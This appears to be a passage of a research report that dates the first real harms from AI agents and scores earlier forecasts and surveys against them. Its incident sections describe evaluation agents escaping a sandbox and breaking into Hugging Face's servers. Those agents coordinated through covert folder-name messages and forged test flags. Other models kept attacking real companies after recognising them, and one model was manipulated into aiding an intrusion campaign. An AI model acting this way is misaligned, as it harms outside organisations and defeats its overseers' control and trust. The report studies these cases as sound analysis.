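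People did much less of the work in the campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude Code that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude Code used standard security tools to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

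Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. It also did not name the victims, and the 80% to 90% figure is its own estimate. Anthropic did disclose some unflattering details, including that Claude often exaggerated its success, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. There is good reason to believe the intrusions happened, but less reason to trust the exact division of labour.

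The date of the first serious case therefore depends on what a forecaster predicted. Criminals had used agents to break into organisations by August 2025 and, if Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, an agent carried out most of an attack that September.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent because the project wanted people to do that work. The agent, which could search the web and publish on a blog, looked up his past contributions and published a post that named him and accused him of prejudice. Unlike people whose own agents delete their files, Shambaugh had not chosen to use the agent.

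The rejected contribution and the post were both public, so there is little doubt about what happened. The dispute is about who was responsible. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post, but outsiders can't check this. Whether the denial is true determines whether this was an incident without an attacker or misuse, but it doesn't change the kind of harm or the date.

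The damage was to Shambaugh's reputation and was probably slight, since many people took his side. A case later in 2026 could have been more dangerous. According to the AI Incident Database, Meta's Muse agent reportedly gave out the home address of a man selling something on Facebook Marketplace in Toronto and arranged a pickup he was not expecting. Neither case supports a forecast that an agent would physically injure or kill a particular person.

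### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious unauthorised access came from evaluation agents, none of which was a deployed product. Some ran on models that customers could also use, but these tests and training runs lacked safeguards that the companies put on their products.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages that was connected to the internet.

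Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On July 8 an agent stuck on a task left a request for help in the package store, written in folder names. Other agents found it and replied. Agents also exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet, and some began looking for clues on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had publicly exposed. The next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the intrusion lasted until July 13.

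Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin those agents' runs, choosing ones with little of their budget left.

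Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts too and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs that might show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

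Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

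This is the best-confirmed case here. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day. The two companies' accounts agree on the essentials, and the outside investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The three researchers investigated on site for six days and focused on July 7 to 13. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded or verify its own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment from OpenAI.

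OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents using the package store to communicate, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

Early coverage differed on whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggested that they may not have considered it cheating. A Hugging Face employee told her that the agent had been fairly cautious and had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A month later, Wijk and colleagues, outside investigators with access to the agents' transcripts, found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. This finding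 is better evidence than the employee's impression, and it matters for forecasts that agents would knowingly exceed their instructions. The agent may still have been cautious about destructive commands.

People also disagree about whether to call this a testing accident. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that this and similar incidents appeared "in deployment, not just in testing". The victims' systems were in everyday use, but the agents were being tested. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that it never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale the same month. The incident matches a forecast that an AI would break out of a test and attack a company, but not one that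 customers' agents would do so.

### Anthropic, Google and other developers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been asked to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments.

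In the worst of the three incidents, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually recognised that the target was real, but this never caused it to stop. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

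Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on a public software registry because a document in the test had mentioned a package of that name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

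Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the models were mostly pursuing the assigned task under a false belief. This is convincing for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognised the real company. The account is Anthropic's own, though Irregular helped with the review and METR was due to conduct an independent one. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

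Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during another test that Irregular ran. Once again, the fictional target had a real company's name and the test had internet access by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company and used credentials it found in a public repository for the other two. It stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

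Google had known about the break-ins since July and confirmed them on September 18, when *The Wall Street Journal* was about to report them. Its explanation was that the companies had suffered no harm and the model had stopped at once (quoted from the newspaper in Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*). By the definitions used here, the Google cases are therefore weaker evidence of realised harm than the Anthropic ones, though unauthorised access did occur.

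Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar accidents in tests run by Irregular. One contractor's mistakes led to the cases at four developers, so these cases are not four independent confirmations that agents were becoming dangerous. OpenAI's Hugging Face case, in which agents found a way around the controls, supports the forecast that agents would escape through their own skill. In the Irregular cases, agents mostly used access that somebody had left open.

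The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access between July 25 and 28, 2026. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used fake identities to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers. Somebody spotted the malicious code, and the project did not accept it. As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed.

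Investigators also found older incidents as the year went on. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The same month, Australia's government began investigating an OpenAI agent's access to its health portals. Investigators could therefore still find a case of unauthorised access earlier than the first one now known.

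The first serious case known so far dates from April 2026, when the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened. OpenAI's agents used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential on May 13, two months before the main attack. It is harder to say when a forecast that agents would knowingly break into a company came true, because Anthropic does not specify which of its three incidents happened in April. If it was the one involving Opus 4.7, the forecast came true that month. Otherwise the best-documented date is July 11, when OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

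Outside evaluations, there is only one weak candidate for an agent gaining access that nobody had told it to gain. The AI Incident Database lists a report that an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a gym's booking system in 2026 and removed another member from a waiting list. The case counts only if the user had not asked the agent to do this.

### First dates

The table gives more than one date where the answer depends on how a forecaster worded the prediction.

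| Kind of harm | Happened | Became public | Case | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | July 2025 | July 18, 2025 | Replit | The owner recovered the data |
| Money loss, with an attacker | March 2025 | March 2025 | AIXBT | The attacker had taken over the operator's controls |
| Money loss, without an attacker | February 2026 | February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 transfer | The sum is a valuation of tokens |
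| Intrusion by misuse | By August 2025 | August 2025 | Extortion of at least 17 organisations | A person directed the agent throughout |
| Intrusion by misuse, mostly carried out by the agent | September 2025 | November 2025 | Campaign against about 30 organisations | The agent's share is Anthropic's estimate |
| Harm to a named person other than the user | February 2026 | February 2026 | Blog post about Scott Shambaugh | The operator's role is uncertain |
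| Unauthorised access nobody ordered, evaluation agents included | April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Earliest Anthropic break-in | The agent had orders to attack a fictional target |
| Unauthorised access nobody ordered, products only | 2026, if at all | 2026 | Gym booking system | Unconfirmed, and the user may have asked for it |

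## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can forecast events under rules written in advance. Metaculus users state a probability or a range of dates, and the site publishes a median of their answers. Manifold users trade shares in an outcome for play money, and the price works as a probability. Both sites had questions about harm from AI before agents were common.

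### The Auto-GPT question of May 2023

The most relevant question is Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have…* (2023). Forecasters predicted when it would first be reported that somebody had used such an agent to do "significant real-world harm". Metaculus opened the question on May 14, 2023, soon after Auto-GPT became popular, and closed it on June 10. The median forecast from the 43 forecasters was May 5, 2024. Half of the probability lay between November 30, 2023 and January 13, 2025, and 4.3% lay after December 30, 2026.

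The question closed so early that nobody could use later news to improve the forecast. Its drawback is the word "significant", since the headline gives no sum of money or number of victims. In November 2025 Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved, with resolution scheduled for January 1, 2027, although the Replit deletion, the AIXBT theft and the extortion of at least 17 organisations were already public. Either the site's staff thought that none of these qualified, or nobody had checked.

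Each candidate for the first serious harm can be placed in the forecast's range even without an official answer. News of the Replit deletion came on July 18, 2025, 186 days into the 716 days between the 75% date and December 30, 2026. Linear interpolation gives 75 + 20.7 × 186/716, or about the 80% point. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Candidate | Became public | Point in the forecast range |
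|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris's broken computer | Autumn 2024 | 64% to 73% |
| AIXBT theft | March 2025 | 77% |
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | 80% |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | August 2025 | 81% |
| Campaign against about 30 organisations | November 2025 | 84% |
| PocketOS deletion | April 2026 | 88% |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | 91% |

The later figures are probably a little low, because forecasters usually assign more probability to the start of such a period than to the end.

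Whichever incident is counted as the first significant harm, it came later than the forecast's median date. The Replit incident came 14 months after the median, and the AIXBT incident about 10 months after. But it is not unusual for a single event to fall at the 80% point of a forecast's distribution. The forecast does worse when scored as a series of yes-or-no predictions. It implied a chance of about 74% that significant harm would be on record by the end of 2024. If the incident with Shlegeris's computer is too minor to count, no such harm was on record by then, and the prediction's Brier score is 0.55 (lower is better), worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The implied 96% chance of harm by the end of 2026 scores 0.002.

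The forecasters may have judged the danger of agents more accurately than their usefulness. Companies began trusting agents with live databases and wallets only in late 2024 and 2025, and serious harm followed within months.

The question is marked "not stated" for kind of harm. The source of harm is less clear, because the phrase "used to do" suggests a person who directs the agent to cause harm. Read strictly, that wording would exclude the Replit incident, and the first good match would be the extortion campaign. This would move the date by only a month, but the question would then not cover the most common source of realised harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue.

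The companion Metaculus question *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (NMorrison, 2023) attracted 226 forecasters, five times as many as the question on harm. They put the chance at 1% by the close on June 30, 2023, and it resolved No. Metaculus also let users forecast the date of first harm on condition that an agent did or did not improve itself by July. The medians on two of these conditional forecasts were March 9, 2024 (Metaculus, 2023) and May 11, 2024 (Metaculus, 2023), close to the unconditional median.

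### Questions that resolved No

In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs…* (2023), 132 forecasters estimated the probability of such an attack before January 1, 2025. The question resolved No, and the final probability on December 31, 2024 was 0.4%. The rules, which Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way…* reproduces, required the attack to kill someone, cause $10 million of damage, or leave a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million unable to carry on its basic functions. The language model did not have to be part of an agent, so an attack by a criminal who had only consulted a chatbot might have counted.

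A final probability of 0.4% earns a Brier score of 0.000016, but it dates from the question's last day and so shows little foresight.

Metaculus publishes another figure that helps here. Its baseline score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, is averaged over the whole life of a question. For a yes-or-no question it works out as

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability given to the outcome that actually happened. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0, and one who gives 80% to the right answer gets +68. The combined forecast on the cyberattack question earned 16.2 on Metaculus. Solving for *p* gives 56%, so the crowd did about as well as a person who said "44% chance of a major attack" on the first day and never changed it. Since the forecast ended near zero, it must have stood above 44% for part of those fifteen months.

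The table sets the closing forecast beside this steady equivalent for three questions, all of which resolved No.

| Event, before 2025 | Question open | Forecasters | Closing probability | Brier score at close | Steady equivalent | Brier score of steady equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack using language models | September 28, 2023 to December 31, 2024 | 132 | 0.4% | 0.00002 | 44% | 0.19 |
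| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, from an AI cyberattack | May 23, 2023 to December 31, 2024 | 84 | 0.5% | 0.00003 | 3.3% | 0.001 |
| Unauthorised access gained independently by an AI | December 9 to 10, 2024 | 29 | 5% | 0.0025 | 4.7% | 0.002 |

The average score is 0.0008 at the close and 0.066 for the steady equivalents, about eighty times higher. Almost all of the difference comes from the cyberattack question. Neither average is evidence of much foresight about agents, because answering 0% to every question would have earned a perfect score of zero.

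The infrastructure question produced the better of the two long-running forecasts. Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack. The high baseline score of 95.1 means that the forecast was low for most of the nineteen months, not just at the end.

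On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred also asked about a theft of intellectual property worth more than $10 million. Metaculus showed 8% in September 2024 and 5% in October. The October average was 10.1%, twice the median, so a few forecasters gave the theft a much higher probability than the rest did. Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed…* resolved No.

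The third question in the table, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access…* (2024), was open for one day, three weeks before its deadline. Bots could forecast alongside people. A forecast of 5% is not especially low for so short a period, since it would amount to a 57% chance over a full year if the risk had stayed constant. The first known case came in April 2026, sixteen months later.

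Manifold's traders also overestimated the chance of a major cyberattack. On September 20, 2024, their copy of the question stood at 30% (Manifold), which gives a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.19 for Metaculus' steady 44%. The comparison favors Manifold because less than fifteen weeks remained before the deadline. At a constant rate, a 30% chance over that period is equivalent to about 72% over a year. Another Metaculus question, with the same wording and a deadline of September 30, 2024, had a final forecast of 35% from 32 forecasters. It also resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.12.

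Through much of 2023 and 2024, forecasters on both sites expected damaging AI-assisted attacks sooner than they came. The Auto-GPT forecasters had also expected harm from agents too soon.

### Unauthorised access before 2033

The longer version of the access question, with a deadline of 2033, stood at 91% on Metaculus in September 2024 and 95% in October. Manifold's market *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access…* stood at 88% in April 2025, with 40 traders.

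Whether the events of 2026 settle the question depends on the meaning of "independently". The background text, which Manifold copied from Metaculus, defines it as without human guidance. The text mentions reports of hackers using machine learning, including a botnet in 2018, as cases that do not qualify. It says the focus is on actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted and that people typically see as morally wrong.

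By that standard, the campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025 does not count, because people chose the targets. Anthropic's test incidents are doubtful cases, because Claude had orders to break into a company and picked the wrong company, or at least a real one.

The Hugging Face break-in is a much stronger case for a Yes. A strict judge could object that OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that the agent was "definitely rogue" in the sense that an instruction to solve a task had led to something clearly unintended, and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to solve it. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents knew the attack was outside their task. Together, this evidence is enough for a Yes under any ordinary reading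 of the question.

The rules of some similar questions would make this harder. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?*, which stood at 89% in July 2025 with 44 traders, requires an AI that was not trained to cause harm. Its rules exclude the example of a student who trains a model to escape toy test environments and then sees it escape a real one, because the market is about harmful goals that arise spontaneously rather than unexpected skill. A sceptic could argue that agents in a hacking test also showed only unexpected skill, but one reply would be that they also chose a target outside the test.

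If the 2033 question resolves Yes, the October 2024 forecast of 95% scores 0.0025, the September one 0.008 and Manifold's 0.014. These scores are good, but most security experts would probably have accepted the statement anyway. The scores also show little about timing, because a 95% chance before 2033 is compatible with a first case in 2025 or in 2032. If the yearly risk were constant, the October forecast would imply a 50% chance of a first case by about September 2026, which is close to what happened, but nothing suggests that forecasters assumed a constant risk.

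Metaculus forecasters seem to have expected a long wait. In November 2025, another Metaculus question, on when an AI would gain unauthorised access to systems "outside its designated environment", had a median forecast of June 6, 2029. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description and came almost three years before that date. If the earliest Anthropic case qualifies, the gap is more than three years.

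This error is the opposite of the one on the Auto-GPT question. In 2023, with crude agents in the news, forecasters expected significant harm within a year, but it took longer. In late 2025, when agents were already doing most of the work in real intrusions, the median forecast for an AI breaking out on its own was more than three years away, and it happened within months. The later forecast falls outside the 2020 to 2024 period, so it is not scored here, but it is a reason not to treat the platforms as consistently alarmist.

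The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. Several tests had already shown frontier models finding new security flaws and chaining them together to take over realistic networks. The UK's AI Security Institute had also described a precedent, in which a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure. But most of this evidence dates from 2026, so a forecaster in 2024 could not have used it, and Epoch AI conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

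### What high thresholds hide

Many questions cover only disasters. In November 2025, Metaculus listed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 40% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. None of the first cases described above comes close to either threshold, so these forecasts don't show whether forecasters anticipated those cases.

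Questions about billion-dollar incidents reveal little about how well forecasters predict harm from agents, as an invented example shows. One forecaster expects 100 agent incidents a year and another expects one. Both think that an incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing more than $1 billion. For the coming year, the first should put the chance of a billion-dollar incident at about 1% and the second at 0.01%. If none happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both almost perfect, even though their expected numbers of incidents differed by a factor of 100. A question about whether agents would cause ten incidents would have given them clearly different scores within months.

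The probability a market gave depended strongly on its threshold for harm. On September 20, 2024, Manifold's *By 2025, a large scale hacking attack relies heavily on LLM hacking…* stood at 16%. It required more than $10 million of damage and a language model that did most of the technical work. The looser cyberattack question, which only required a model to matter in some important way, stood at 30%. A third market, on whether targeted phishing with a language model's help would do at least $1 million of damage before 2025, stood at 68%. The markets differ in more than the amount of damage they required, but each price depends mostly on its market's rules, so none of them is a general probability of AI-enabled crime.

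Rules about cause can exclude as much as rules about size. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, an early 2025 comparison of the two platforms, the Metaculus questions on deaths and damage count only disasters in which an AI behaves unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a person ordered or that resulted from negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running during the tests. If a similar accident caused $1 billion in damage, the damage question could still resolve No because the developer had been negligent.

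The clearest example is a Manifold market from 2026, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* It describes a coding agent irrecoverably deleting an important database without anyone intending damage, an accident almost exactly like those at Replit and PocketOS. But the market counts such an accident only if the company is worth more than $10 billion and the damage exceeds $1 billion, bankrupts the company or halves its market value. In April 2026, the month PocketOS lost its data, seven traders put the chance at 21%. The market's description had the kind and source of harm right, but the PocketOS accident was too small to count toward the result.

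Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* listed possible events, many of them small, and 27 traders had bet on them by May 2025. The price was 70% for any incident involving prompt injection in a live product, even one where a user only got somebody banned from a chat room. It was 47% for a serious incident due to a misaligned agent, with more than $100,000 of damage or a serious injury, and 46% for a cybersecurity incident due to a misaligned agent.

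The definition of a cybersecurity incident explicitly included deleting important live data, which Replit's agent did two months later. But the rules for a misaligned agent required unambiguous proof that it had acted maliciously and on purpose, and the Replit incident does not meet that standard. The nearest option that did not require malice, a cybersecurity incident caused by "AI inference in production", traded at 35%. Traders therefore considered a malicious agent more likely than what looks like the closest match to an ordinary mistake, although it is debatable whether a coding agent working on a live database counts as "AI inference in production".

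One trader, William Gunn, complained that evidence in such cases is never direct and unambiguous, and suggested wording the options around what the market's creator would believe. The creator replied that the misalignment rules were deliberately strict. Gunn has a point, because if nobody can ever prove intent, the price of a market that requires such proof depends more on the standard of proof than on how agents behave.

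A question can also be hard to resolve as "yes" even when its damage threshold is low. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption…* (2025) required only a two-hour outage or losses of more than $1 million. But the attack also had to use AI substantially, hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country, and come from a group that a government or major security firm tied to a state. The 67 forecasters put the probability at 4% when the question closed on July 1, 2026. No qualifying attack occurred, so the forecast scored 0.0016. Again, the score does not reflect the many smaller incidents that did occur.

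### Leo Gao's market on a warning shot

A warning shot is a limited AI failure serious enough to change how people treat larger risks. The alignment researcher Leo Gao asked Manifold traders, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* The market probability was 16% on April 5, 2025, and 18% on December 14, 2025, with about 70 traders.

Gao's rules require a single event to make several major AI organisations change direction sharply at the same time and put much more effort into alignment. The rules set no minimum damage, and even a compelling demonstration could qualify. At least two of the organisations must come from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although another sentence in the rules reads "more than 2". A company could show the change by publicly calling the event a warning shot and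 announcing new priorities, or through its research output.

Gao's reply to one trader suggests that he read his own rules strictly. The trader had suggested that OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might count. Gao disagreed, writing that no single event had caused the wait and no other laboratory had suddenly shifted.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the first half of the rules well. MINT Research reports that OpenAI's public account uses the words "warning shot". The second half, which requires another listed organisation to change course sharply because of the same event, is harder to apply. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement, but it is not on the list. Google and DeepMind are listed separately although Google owns DeepMind, so a single decision there might count once or twice. Gao reserved ambiguous cases for his own judgement.

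The December 2025 price would score 0.03 if the answer is No and 0.67 if it is Yes. Neither score would be good evidence about the traders' view of agent harm. A trader who predicted the Hugging Face break-in in detail but expected rival companies to carry on as before should have bet on No, while one who expected a minor scare and a nervous industry should have bet on Yes.

### Few forecasters and play money

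Several of these numbers come from very few people. With 43 forecasters, one outlier cannot move the median much, but the 16% on a large hacking attack came from seven traders. In January 2025 Metaculus opened *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal…* (Metaculus, 2025), which showed 19% from three forecasters. Small markets can also give inconsistent probabilities. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found two markets, each with fewer than 15 traders, that put the chance of an AI disaster before 2029 at 56% for one that kills at least 10,000 people and 55% for one that kills at least 1,000. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

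Pricing errors last longer when traders bet play money. In mid-December 2024, Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* stood at 12%, with about two weeks left and no sign of an outbreak. Betting on No would have earned a nearly certain profit, but only in play money. In the same month, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs…* stood at 0.5%. The Manifold question was broader because it set no minimum damage, but that hardly explains a probability 24 times as high. The Manifold market later resolved No with 108 traders (Manifold), so even a crowd of that size had not corrected the price.

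The incentive is even weaker on distant questions, where a correct bet ties up a trader's play money for years. This affects the 2033 question on Manifold more than on Metaculus, which has no market. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, including elections with far more traders, so it is weak evidence of the accuracy of a market with seven traders.

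The person who settles a market can matter as much as the traders. Rob Toews was to judge the outcome of Manifold's market on his own prediction, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, which stood at 48% in April 2025. Another Manifold market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses…*, had 70 traders in July 2025 and put the chance at 34% by the end of 2026. One trader argued that the event might already have happened, if a chatbot had written the bug behind the CrowdStrike outage. The market's creator was reluctant to blame an AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted.

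## Surveys and expert panels

Most surveys take one answer from each person by a known date, so respondents can't revise their forecasts as the date in the question approaches, as they can on Metaculus. But between 2022 and 2024 the organisers asked mostly about human extinction, disasters on a national or global scale, and how capable AI would become. They almost never asked about harms as small as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person.

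### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeatedly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. About 740 of them answered in the summer of 2022, and the survey's questions about harm were mainly about extinction. One group of 149 people gave a median probability of 5% for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another 162 people gave a median of 10% for the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because the second outcome is one form of the first and cannot be more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two medians from the 2023 survey, with 1,321 and 661 people, so the gap probably comes from the wording rather than from chance.

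In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers responded in October, 15% of those invited. A subset of 1,345 answered a broader question about harm, rating how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They most often chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%), followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening economic inequality (71%).

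Most of the five scenarios that caused the most concern are forms of misuse, and none describes an agent that does damage while carrying out its assigned task. Neither does another scenario the researchers discuss, in which biased systems make injustice worse. The ratings can't be scored as forecasts, because a person might be concerned about something unlikely but terrible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate likelihood from severity.

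Another question was closer to what real agents later did. About 650 people estimated how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have certain traits. Of these, 82.3% answered "likely" or "very likely" for finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. OpenAI's evaluation agents did this in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how their test was scored. But game-playing programs had found unintended shortcuts for years before the survey, so this was easy to predict. The only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was taking actions to attain power. Agents gained full control of a Hugging Face production machine seventeen years before 2043, though it is debatable whether they were seeking power or just trying to finish a test.

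The researchers also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would carry out a request literally, even where the person wanted something else. Of the researchers, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The problem resembles the cases in the ROGUE-AI catalogue where an agent did roughly what its user asked but took a drastic step without approval. The researchers rated how important and how hard the problem was, but were not asked when it would first hurt somebody.

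If AI Impacts had asked in 2022 when AI agents would first cause harm, respondents would probably have given dates that were too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys with what AI could do by early 2023. The 2016 respondents placed as many milestones too early as too late. The 2022 respondents did much worse, putting five tasks between four and ten years away when ChatGPT performed all five about three months after the survey ended. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Someone who thought in 2022 that competent agents were a decade away had little reason to expect harm from them in 2025.

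### What the Forecasting Research Institute asked

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict and how they can improve. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants made their last changes to their forecasts on October 31, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. ChatGPT was released a month later.

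The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. Participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other.

Results on near-term questions have not settled the disagreement. Thirty-eight of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people who did well on these questions were about as worried about the long run as people who did badly. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

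In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

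The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A group could reach that conclusion from tests, without anyone being harmed.

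A related study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), did include actual harm. It drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about events that would change their view of extinction risk. The thresholds were high. One "warning shot" would count only if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did something like freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

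Another warning shot, with a deadline of 2050, is closer to what has happened. It would occur if an AI developer tried to disable or destroy a system costing more than $5 million after the system had sought power, for example by hacking or taking control of financial accounts. The Hugging Face agents did hack, but the break-in would count only if stopping a test run amounts to disabling a system and looking for clues about a test amounts to seeking power.

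### Were small harms worth asking about?

The institute has a good defence for omitting small harms, which is that it was studying catastrophe. Its researchers judged a question by how much the answer would change a person's estimate of the final outcome. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the earlier event, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*).

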